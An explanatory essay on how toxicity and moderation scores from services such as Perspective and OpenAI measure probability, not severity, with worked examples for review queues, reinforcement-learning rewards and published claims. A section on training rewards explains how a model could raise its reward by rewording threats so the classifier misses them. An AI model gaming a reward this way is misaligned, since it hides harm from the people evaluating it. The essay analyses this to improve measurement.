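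OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. *Moderation* defines the score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. Its sample result, for a frame from a war film, has 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. These scores indicate fairly high confidence that the frame shows violence and low confidence that the violence is graphic. The 0.86 doesn't mean that the violence is extreme.

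Some of OpenAI's categories separate graver harms from milder ones. For example, harassment that includes violence or serious harm has its own category. A developer can therefore base the severity weight on the category and take the probability from the score. But the model seems to detect the graver categories less well. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a result of 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Every graver subcategory has a lower result than its parent category. Rarity may explain part of the difference, since this measure tends to be lower for rare categories even if the model ranks texts equally well.

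A confidence score is not necessarily a calibrated probability. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, reproduces older documentation in which OpenAI warned that "the scores should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide omits that sentence, but OpenAI still tells developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on the scores when the model changes. It also advises them to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions.

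| Service | What it reports | What a developer still needs for expected severity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Probability, in four levels | Severity, and a number for each level of probability |
| Google Cloud | Probability and severity, as separate scores | Calibration, and weights that correspond to the severity scores |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity, from 0 to 7 | Probability, and a weight for each level |
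| Amazon Bedrock | Confidence, in four levels | Severity, and a number for each level of confidence |
| OpenAI moderation | Confidence, from 0 to 1 | Calibration, and a weight for each category |

### Ordering a review queue

Suppose a moderator has two messages to review. One is almost certainly an insult, with a probability of 0.95. The other may be a threat, with a probability of 0.30. The forum considers a real threat 20 times as bad as an insult, so it gives the insult a weight of 1 and the threat a weight of 20. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives the expected severity:

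| Message | Probability | Weight | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Possible threat | 0.30 | 20 | 6 |

Sorting by probability puts the insult first. Sorting by expected severity puts the threat first, by a wide margin.

The forum doesn't need to defend the number 20. The threat comes first whenever

0.30 × weight of threat > 0.95 × weight of insult

which means that the threat's weight must be more than 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, times the insult's. Someone who considers a threat 4 times as bad as an insult and someone who considers it 1,000 times as bad would review these messages in the same order.

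Exact weights matter more when the threat is less likely:

| Probability that the threat is real | Weight ratio above which it comes before the insult |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 0.30 | 3.2 |
| 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 0.02 | 47.5 |
| 0.001 | 950 |

If one moderator sets the ratio at 5 and another sets it at 50, they agree about the first two rows and the last one, and disagree only about threats with a probability between 0.019 and 0.19. A forum can therefore try a low and a high value for each weight and debate only the messages whose order changes.

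Meta, which owns Facebook, ranks posts for human review mainly by severity, virality and the likelihood that they break its rules. Probability plays a bigger part in deciding whether anyone reviews a post at all. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company's systems may remove a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain, and otherwise rank it for human review. This division makes sense because nobody checks an automatic removal first, whereas a reviewer who opens a harmless post loses only a little time.

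### What the product assumes

The probability and the weight must describe the same event, as in the rule for setting cut-offs. If the weight of 20 is for a real threat, 0.30 must be the probability that the threat is real, not a toxicity score.

The severity weight must also leave probability out, or multiplying it by the probability counts probability twice. The two are easy to mix up. Meta explains severity in terms of how likely a post is to cause harm, which, taken literally, is another probability. By that measure, a post certain to cause slight embarrassment would be more severe than one with a small chance of getting somebody killed.

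Weights need a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios, which severity levels don't have. Microsoft's scale puts "I hate you" at level 2 for hate and threats of violent acts at level 4 for violence. Multiplying these levels by the probabilities in the example gives 1.9 for the insult and 1.2 for the threat, so the insult ranks above the threat. Anyone who combines the scores this way is treating a threat as only twice as bad as an insult, probably without noticing.

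Google's severity score has a similar problem. In one of its sample results, a severity score of 0.28 counts as LOW. Since the maximum is 1, weighting texts by this score would give even the worst one at most about 3.5 times the weight of that example. It is better to treat the levels as labels and choose a weight for each, such as 0, 1, 5 and 20 for Google's four.

Many messages could cause more than one kind of harm. The expected severity of such a message is the sum of each possible harm's probability times its severity. If an insult has a severity of 1 and a real threat has a severity of 20, a message with a 60% chance of being an insult, a 10% chance of being a real threat and a 30% chance of being harmless has an expected severity of 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.6.

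The product of probability and severity leaves out how many people will see a message. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) measures total impact as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. If the insult will reach ten times as many people as usual, its expected severity could rise from 0.95 to 9.5, more than the threat's 6. This adjustment suits public insults better than threats, because a threat can terrify its target even if nobody else reads it.

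Multiplying probability by severity can give a small chance of a disaster the same score as a certain but minor harm. A forum that doesn't want this can add a separate rule, such as requiring a person to read every message with more than a 1% chance of being a credible threat to someone's life, wherever it falls in the queue.

### The objection that weights are value judgements

Nobody can measure how many insults are as bad as one death threat. People who have received threats may answer very differently from people who haven't, and a company that sets the number at 20 in its software makes a moral opinion look like a technical fact. In 2018, Facebook raised the same difficulty about comparing the severity of terrorist propaganda with that of images of child sexual abuse, and said that "we can't numerically compare their impact".

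But leaving out the weights is still a judgement about severity. Sorting by probability gives every kind of harm a weight of 1, so it treats a real death threat as no worse than a real insult. By the cost rule, using a single cut-off for all texts likewise assumes that how bad a miss is, relative to a false alarm, is the same whatever the text contains. People keep using these weights because they are unstated, and almost nobody would defend them if they were written down.

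This answer shows that some weights are unavoidable, but it doesn't show which weights are right. The objection is still a good reason to publish the weights, consult the people most often targeted, and avoid more precision than the decision requires. Facebook similarly concluded that it could not put numbers on different harms but could "categorize and prioritize" them. As the queue shows, a rough ranking with a minimum ratio between the levels is often enough.

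### Toxicity scores as training rewards

Probability can also stand in for severity when developers train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes texts, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes texts with high rewards more likely. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) and Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, both used this reward to make models less toxic:

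reward = 1 − Perspective's toxicity score

Cao and colleagues' reward is the estimated probability that a reader would not call the text toxic, and their graphs correctly label it "non-toxic probability". It is a reasonable reward for making objectionable text rarer, but it does not include severity.

Suppose that training changes an insult so that its score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and changes a threat so that its score falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the scores are the true probabilities of an insult and a threat, with the same weights as before, the changes compare as follows:

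| Change | Increase in reward | Weight | Reduction in expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Threat, 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |

The insult earns the larger increase, although changing the threat prevents 15 times as much expected harm.

The gap between the rewards for removing insults and removing threats can widen when insults are more frequent. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are insults scoring 0.9 and 1% are veiled threats scoring 0.4. Replacing all the insults with harmless text that scores 0 would raise the average reward by 0.09, while replacing all the threats would raise it by only 0.004. With severity weights of 1 for insults and 20 for threats, the gains would be 0.09 and 0.08, so the two problems would deserve about equal attention.

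A model can also earn a higher reward by making harmful text harder to recognise. An open threat to burn down someone's house might score 0.95 and earn 0.05. The reworded threat "Lovely wooden porch you have" scored 0.41 in the earlier example, so it would earn 0.59. That increase of 0.54 is greater than the reward for softening the insult, even though a recipient who understands the message is in just as much danger.

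Multiplying the probability by a severity weight doesn't solve this problem. With a weight of 20 for both threats, the expected severity would be 0.95 × 20 = 19 for the open threat and 0.41 × 20 = 8.2 for the veiled one, so the rewording would still look like an improvement. The reward has to come from a classifier or person that recognises the veiled threat.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* also tried a more detailed reward. It scores the text again after each sentence and rewards the sentence by the amount that the score fell. If P₀ is the score before the first sentence and Pₙ the score after the last, the rewards add up to

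(P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + … + (Pₙ₋₁ − Pₙ) = P₀ − Pₙ

When the rewards for each sentence are added up, the intermediate scores cancel out. The total differs from the original reward, 1 − Pₙ, only by 1 − P₀, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. Rewarding each sentence separately therefore helps a model learn which sentence lowered the reward, but it ranks complete texts in the same order.

Rewarding each sentence by how much it changes the toxicity score can also barely penalize a severe sentence. If an opening insult raises the score from 0.05 to 0.90, the insult gets a reward of −0.85. If the next sentence is a death threat and raises the score from 0.90 to 0.97, the threat gets −0.07. The threat's penalty is about a twelfth of the insult's because most readers had already objected to the text.

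### What the training experiments measured

The arithmetic shows that the reward can favour the less important change and can rise when harmful content is disguised, but not that a trained model will behave that way. Harmless text scores higher than a veiled threat, so the reward doesn't encourage disguise in a model that can always write something harmless. It does so when something else, such as a hostile prompt or a second reward for following instructions, pushes the model towards harmful content.

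These rewards lowered toxicity scores in the experiments. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* reports that the sentence-level reward achieved lower toxicity in fewer training steps than the whole-text reward, and kept the writing more fluent. Cao and colleagues trained models on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using a second language model as a critic to identify which parts of a text were responsible for its reward. Their method reduced the rate of toxic outputs more than any method they compared it with.

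Cao and colleagues measured this success with expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, calculated from Perspective's scores on 25 outputs per prompt. Perspective therefore provided both the training reward and the test scores. If a model had learned to write threats that Perspective missed, both metrics would have improved, so the test can't show whether this happened.

There is better evidence that detoxification can also make models less able to write about marginalised groups. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) discusses this side effect in earlier methods. The false alarms described earlier could explain it, since a model can lower its toxicity scores by avoiding the subjects that trigger them. The paper proposes training with a reward model designed to reduce this bias, and reports better results than existing methods. But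 the reward was still a prediction of toxicity, so it corrected one kind of error without adding a measure of severity.

The same paper proposes human preferences between continuations as a future source of rewards. These rewards could reflect severity, because a person can prefer an insult to a death threat even if both are toxic. But they will do so only if raters compare harmful texts with each other. If every comparison is between a harmful text and a harmless one, the preferences add little to the original yes-or-no label.

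Developers could also use the weighted average from the section on severe toxicity, T + (b − 1)V, as a penalty. If a "very toxic" answer counts 20 times as much as a "toxic" one (b = 20), that section's mild insult (T = 0.98, V = 0.02) gets a penalty of 1.4 and the porch remark (T = 0.41, V = 0.30) gets 6.1. The porch remark's penalty assumes that the classifier reproduces the answers of the 30% of readers who understood it, but today's classifiers often fail to do this with coded language.

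To test whether such a penalty works, researchers would need people to grade the severity of outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The sample should include texts with low toxicity scores, because if training taught the model to disguise its threats, those threats would score low.

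## Checking and rewording published toxicity claims

Papers, software guides and news reports often turn toxicity scores into sentences such as "model A is 30% less toxic". Six questions usually show what such a sentence can mean:

1. Which attribute does the number describe, and what question produced it?
2. Which classifier produced it, in which version and on what date?
3. What cut-off did the researchers use, if any?
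4. How did they combine the scores of many texts into one figure?
5. Did anyone rate severity?
6. Does the wording claim frequency, certainty or degree?

Toxicity scores can support claims about frequency, such as "4% of the replies scored above 0.5", and about certainty, such as "readers would probably call this reply toxic". Claims about degree, such as "this reply is extremely toxic", need severity ratings.

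### Where the number came from

*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online support for victims of technology-facilitated abuse, shows that good reporting can fit in one paragraph. The researchers scored 10,845 English Reddit comments on six Perspective attributes in July 2025 and counted scores above 0.5 as positive. For each thread, they recorded whether any comments were flagged and how many. They call the scores "signals of potentially harmful language, not definitive judgments" about what an author intended.

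They also give the version as v1alpha1, which identifies the interface rather than the model behind it. Perspective doesn't publish version numbers for its models, so Hartmann and colleagues recorded the time of each query as the closest substitute. For a claim based on Perspective, the date is therefore more informative than the version.

The same word can describe different quantities. In one experiment, Yue and Vance gave language models Perspective's definition of toxicity and asked them to rate comments from 0, "not toxic at all", to 100, "extremely toxic". A rating of 80 is a degree of toxicity, while a Perspective score of 0.80 is a probability, but a table could list both as "toxicity". AWS's *Score definitions* describes a "severity score" between 0 and 1 for Amazon Bedrock's content filters, where 1 indicates the closest match to the filter's criteria. This score doesn't measure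 severity, because a mild insult could match the definition of an insult perfectly.

Knowing the cut-off can change how a headline should be read. According to the headline of AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, the tool rates people of colour and gay people as "toxic". In the opening example, Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, compared with 3% for the same sentence with "French man". Both sentences would count as non-toxic at a cut-off of 50%. The example supports the different but still serious claim that Perspective gave a harmless sentence about ten times the probability of being toxic when the speaker was a Black woman. It doesn't show that Perspective rated the sentence as ten times as toxic.

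Researchers also combine scores in ways that a short claim rarely reveals:

- *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* divides each podcast segment into chunks and uses the highest chunk's score, so a longer segment has more chances of a high score.
- *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a family of language models, gives an empty response a score of 0, so a model can lower its average by writing nothing.
- *GLM-130B* (2022), which presents a Chinese and English language model, scores only the first complete sentence of each response, because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with sentence length.

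These choices are all defensible, but a reader who doesn't know about them could mistake a difference in length for a difference in toxicity.

*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, rejects Perspective because its scores represent likelihood "rather than providing a true measure of severity". The researchers instead had Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, rate posts from 1 (benign) to 5 (highly toxic). GPT-4.1-nano performed better in their tests but cost nearly ten times as much. The Gemma ratings are more suitable for claims about severity because they use a scale of degree. But a model produced them, so a reader would want to know how well its highest ratings match people's judgements.

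### What the wording claims

Many texts define the score correctly but then treat it as a measure of severity. Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, a guide to searching the Civil Comments, defines the toxicity label as the fraction of raters who considered a comment toxic. It then tells users that "the higher the percentage, the more toxic the comment is". Its sample query finds comments with at least 90%. A comment with four raters reaches that threshold only if all four called it toxic, but all four may have thought it only mildly toxic. An accurate version would be "the higher the percentage, the larger the share of raters who called the comment toxic". Classifier errors play no part in this mistake, because the label comes directly from people.

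OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveSampleEvaluator* (2025), part of the documentation for a text-filtering tool, correctly describes Perspective's output as "toxicity probability scores". But another OpenDCAI page labels scores from 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate toxicity" and scores from 0.7 to 1.0 "high toxicity". The labels do little harm in that page's example, where the filter removes everything above 0.5 regardless of label. They would matter more if someone used them to report how many "moderately toxic" texts a dataset contains, since a text scoring 0.5 might appall half of its readers.

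*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, the 2026 replication study, claims to have "quantified the severity of toxic degeneration" in GPT-2. It then reports the distribution of Perspective scores and the share of continuations (4.2%) in the "Danger Zone", which starts at 0.5. Most of the study's conclusions are about how often GPT-2 produces toxic text, so replacing "severity" with "frequency" would correct the sentence without affecting those conclusions.

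"Danger Zone" is harder to defend. A score of 0.5 doesn't show that a text is dangerous, and the name implies that everything below 0.5 is safe. The study tested DExperts, a technique that steers a model away from toxic language as it generates text, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech. It reports that 98.5% of the continuations were "safe" because they scored below 0.5. But it also describes Perspective as imperfect at detecting implicit toxicity, so some of those continuations may be hate speech that Perspective missed. The result supports only the weaker claim that Perspective flagged 1.5% of the continuations.

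Two papers from December 2021 describe similar measurements in different words. *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, reports that as the toxicity of prompts increases, "larger models respond with greater toxicity". *GLaM* adapts the same method but labels its graph axes "toxicity probability". It warns that even prompts with low scores are very likely to lead to some continuation that would be "judged as toxic by most people reviewing it", according to Perspective's predicted probability. This wording makes clear who would judge the text and where the estimate comes from. The Gopher result could similarly be reworded to say that the more likely readers are to call a prompt toxic, the more likely they are to call a larger model's continuation toxic.

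*aiXamine* (2025) is careful too, explaining that a score of 0.7 means 7 out of 10 human moderators would consider the text toxic. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) likewise say that 0.8 means about 80% of users would consider the text toxic, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the scale as running from "non-toxic" to "highly toxic".

Habibi and colleagues' own examples show why that description is misleading. An obscene rant against the Mexican government scored 0.99, while a tweet suggesting that gay people, Black people and Mexicans be put on an island together scored 0.57. Many readers would consider the second tweet worse. Habibi and colleagues also had a language model rephrase toxic tweets to remove the offensive language. The new version of the second tweet uses politer terms for the groups but still suggests putting them on an island. A lower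 score for this version would indicate that fewer readers are likely to call it toxic, but not that the idea is less harmful.

The same mistake occurs in the description of expected maximum toxicity in RealToxicityPrompts, and in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, which used toxicity scores to sort material by severity. A Detoxify user avoided it by asking whether Detoxify's scores showed probability or "extent".

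### How common the misreading is

Nobody knows how common this misreading is. In the largest review of research using Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues covered 241 papers but did not count how often researchers confused probability with severity.

They searched three databases of academic papers and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they obtained the full text of 397 papers, 229 of which used Perspective. They found 12 more by tracing the datasets they had rescored back to the papers that introduced them. The first author classified every paper by hand, mostly from passages of up to 400 characters on either side of each mention of Perspective. As a check, a language model also classified the papers. Its labels matched his in 97.2% of cases on whether to include a paper and in 80.3% on the type of use. He reconsidered every disagreement and changed three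 labels.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |
| Total | 241 |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers made "claims reaching past what the tool could support". Their main example is researchers who set out to study hate speech, political incivility or language model safety, but measure toxicity without acknowledging the difference. They cite a test by Gervais and others (2025) on tweets from members of the US Congress. Even at the best cut-off, Perspective scored only 0.33 out of 1 against human judgements of incivility, on a measure that combines precision and recall. This is good evidence that toxicity scores can be a poor measure of incivility, but Hartmann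 and colleagues don't report how many of the 241 papers made this mistake.

Short passages around the word "Perspective" show what a paper used the tool for, but they are less suitable for finding places where the score is misread as severity, because a paper can define the score correctly in its methods section and still treat it as severity in its conclusions. A count of these misreadings could start with the 140 papers that Hartmann and colleagues' published classification lists as using Perspective for evaluation, social science or filtering. Two people could read each paper's results and conclusions and independently record whether its claims are about frequency, certainty or degree.

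### "Model A is 30% less toxic"

This claim could describe several different results:

| What fell by 30% | Model B | Model A | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs at or above the cut-off | 4.0% | 2.8% | "2.8% of A's outputs scored 0.5 or more, compared with 4.0% of B's" |
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.14 | "A's outputs had an average toxicity score of 0.14, compared with 0.20 for B's" |
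| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.50 | 0.35 | "The highest score among 25 outputs per prompt averaged 0.35 for A and 0.50 for B" |

None of these results shows that A's toxic outputs are 30% milder. Even severity ratings from 1 to 5 couldn't show that, because the scale has no meaningful zero.

*GLM-130B* reports average scores over 25 continuations per prompt and concludes that the model has a lower "toxicity rate" than GPT-3 and is "less prone to generating toxic content". "Less prone" is reasonable because it refers to frequency, and a calibrated average estimates how often readers would object. "Toxicity rate" is riskier because readers could take it to mean the share of outputs above a cut-off.

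The comparison also requires scores from the same version of the classifier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a newer version, the number that counted as toxic fell by nearly half. If someone scored model B with the older version and model A with the newer one, A could appear 30% less toxic even if both models wrote the same words.

### "The most toxic comments"

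People usually use this phrase for the comments with the highest scores. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that talk to people who post toxic comments, includes a random sample of comments that moderators had removed and Perspective had flagged. Three of them show the problem:

| Comment | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| A five-word obscenity aimed at another user | 0.93 |
| A tirade calling someone's Indian parents losers and worse | 0.86 |
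| A complaint that politicians are stupid and that only merit should count | 0.83 |

By score, the obscenity is the "most toxic" comment, and the complaint about politicians is almost level with the tirade. Most people would probably consider the tirade by far the worst of the three. The wording "the comments with the highest toxicity scores" is always accurate. "The comments that readers are most likely to call toxic" is also fair if someone has checked the scores against readers' answers. A researcher who wants to find the most severe comments needs people to grade comments for severity, including some with lower scores.

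### "Average toxicity rose"

If scores are calibrated as reader shares, their average is the chance that a randomly chosen reader would call a randomly chosen text toxic. Suppose that the average on a forum rises from 0.10 to 0.13. Out of every 1,000 times that someone reads a comment, we would then expect 130 objections instead of 100. Very different changes can produce this result:

| Before | After |
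|---|---|
| 100 comments score 1 and 900 score 0 | 130 comments score 1 and 870 score 0 |
| All 1,000 comments score 0.10 | All 1,000 comments score 0.13 |
| 100 comments score 1 and 900 score 0 | 100 comments score 1 and 669 score 0 |

In the first row, the forum has more comments that everyone finds toxic. In the second, every comment has become slightly more likely to draw an objection. In the third, the forum has the same number of toxic comments but 231 fewer harmless ones, perhaps because some polite users left. A researcher should report the number of comments and the distribution of scores along with the average to distinguish these cases.

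The average score is almost no guide to severity. If 100 of the 1,000 comments are mild insults scoring 0.98 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.098. Replacing all the insults with death threats scoring 0.999 would raise it only to 0.0999. Replacing the 100 insults with 50 death threats would lower it to about 0.05, and someone could then report that toxicity had halved, even though the forum had become far more dangerous.

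An average toxicity score can also change because the classifier changed. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), which estimated how common toxic comments were on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, found that Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022. Estimates that didn't adjust properly for this fell sharply. When the researchers converted the scores into calibrated probabilities, the estimates rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter. They also found that a score of 0.5 meant a higher probability of a toxic label on YouTube than on the other platforms, so two platforms with the same average score may have different shares of toxic comments.

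*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares platforms in this way. It defines Perspective's score correctly. For discussions of the 2016 US election, it reports toxicity of about 0.30 on Reddit and 0.15 on Twitter, and interprets the difference as "a more contentious tone" on Reddit.

The way Xu and colleagues calculated these figures makes that interpretation doubtful. They combined each user's posts into one text before scoring it, although Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text. They also removed extreme values before averaging, which could have excluded some of the most hostile users. If Perspective's scores rise with length, as *GLM-130B* suggests, Reddit's longer comments could account for part of the difference. An accurate claim would be that "Reddit users' combined posts had about twice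 the typical toxicity score of Twitter users' combined posts". To show that Reddit's tone was more contentious, they would need people to rate the hostility of a random sample of posts from both platforms.
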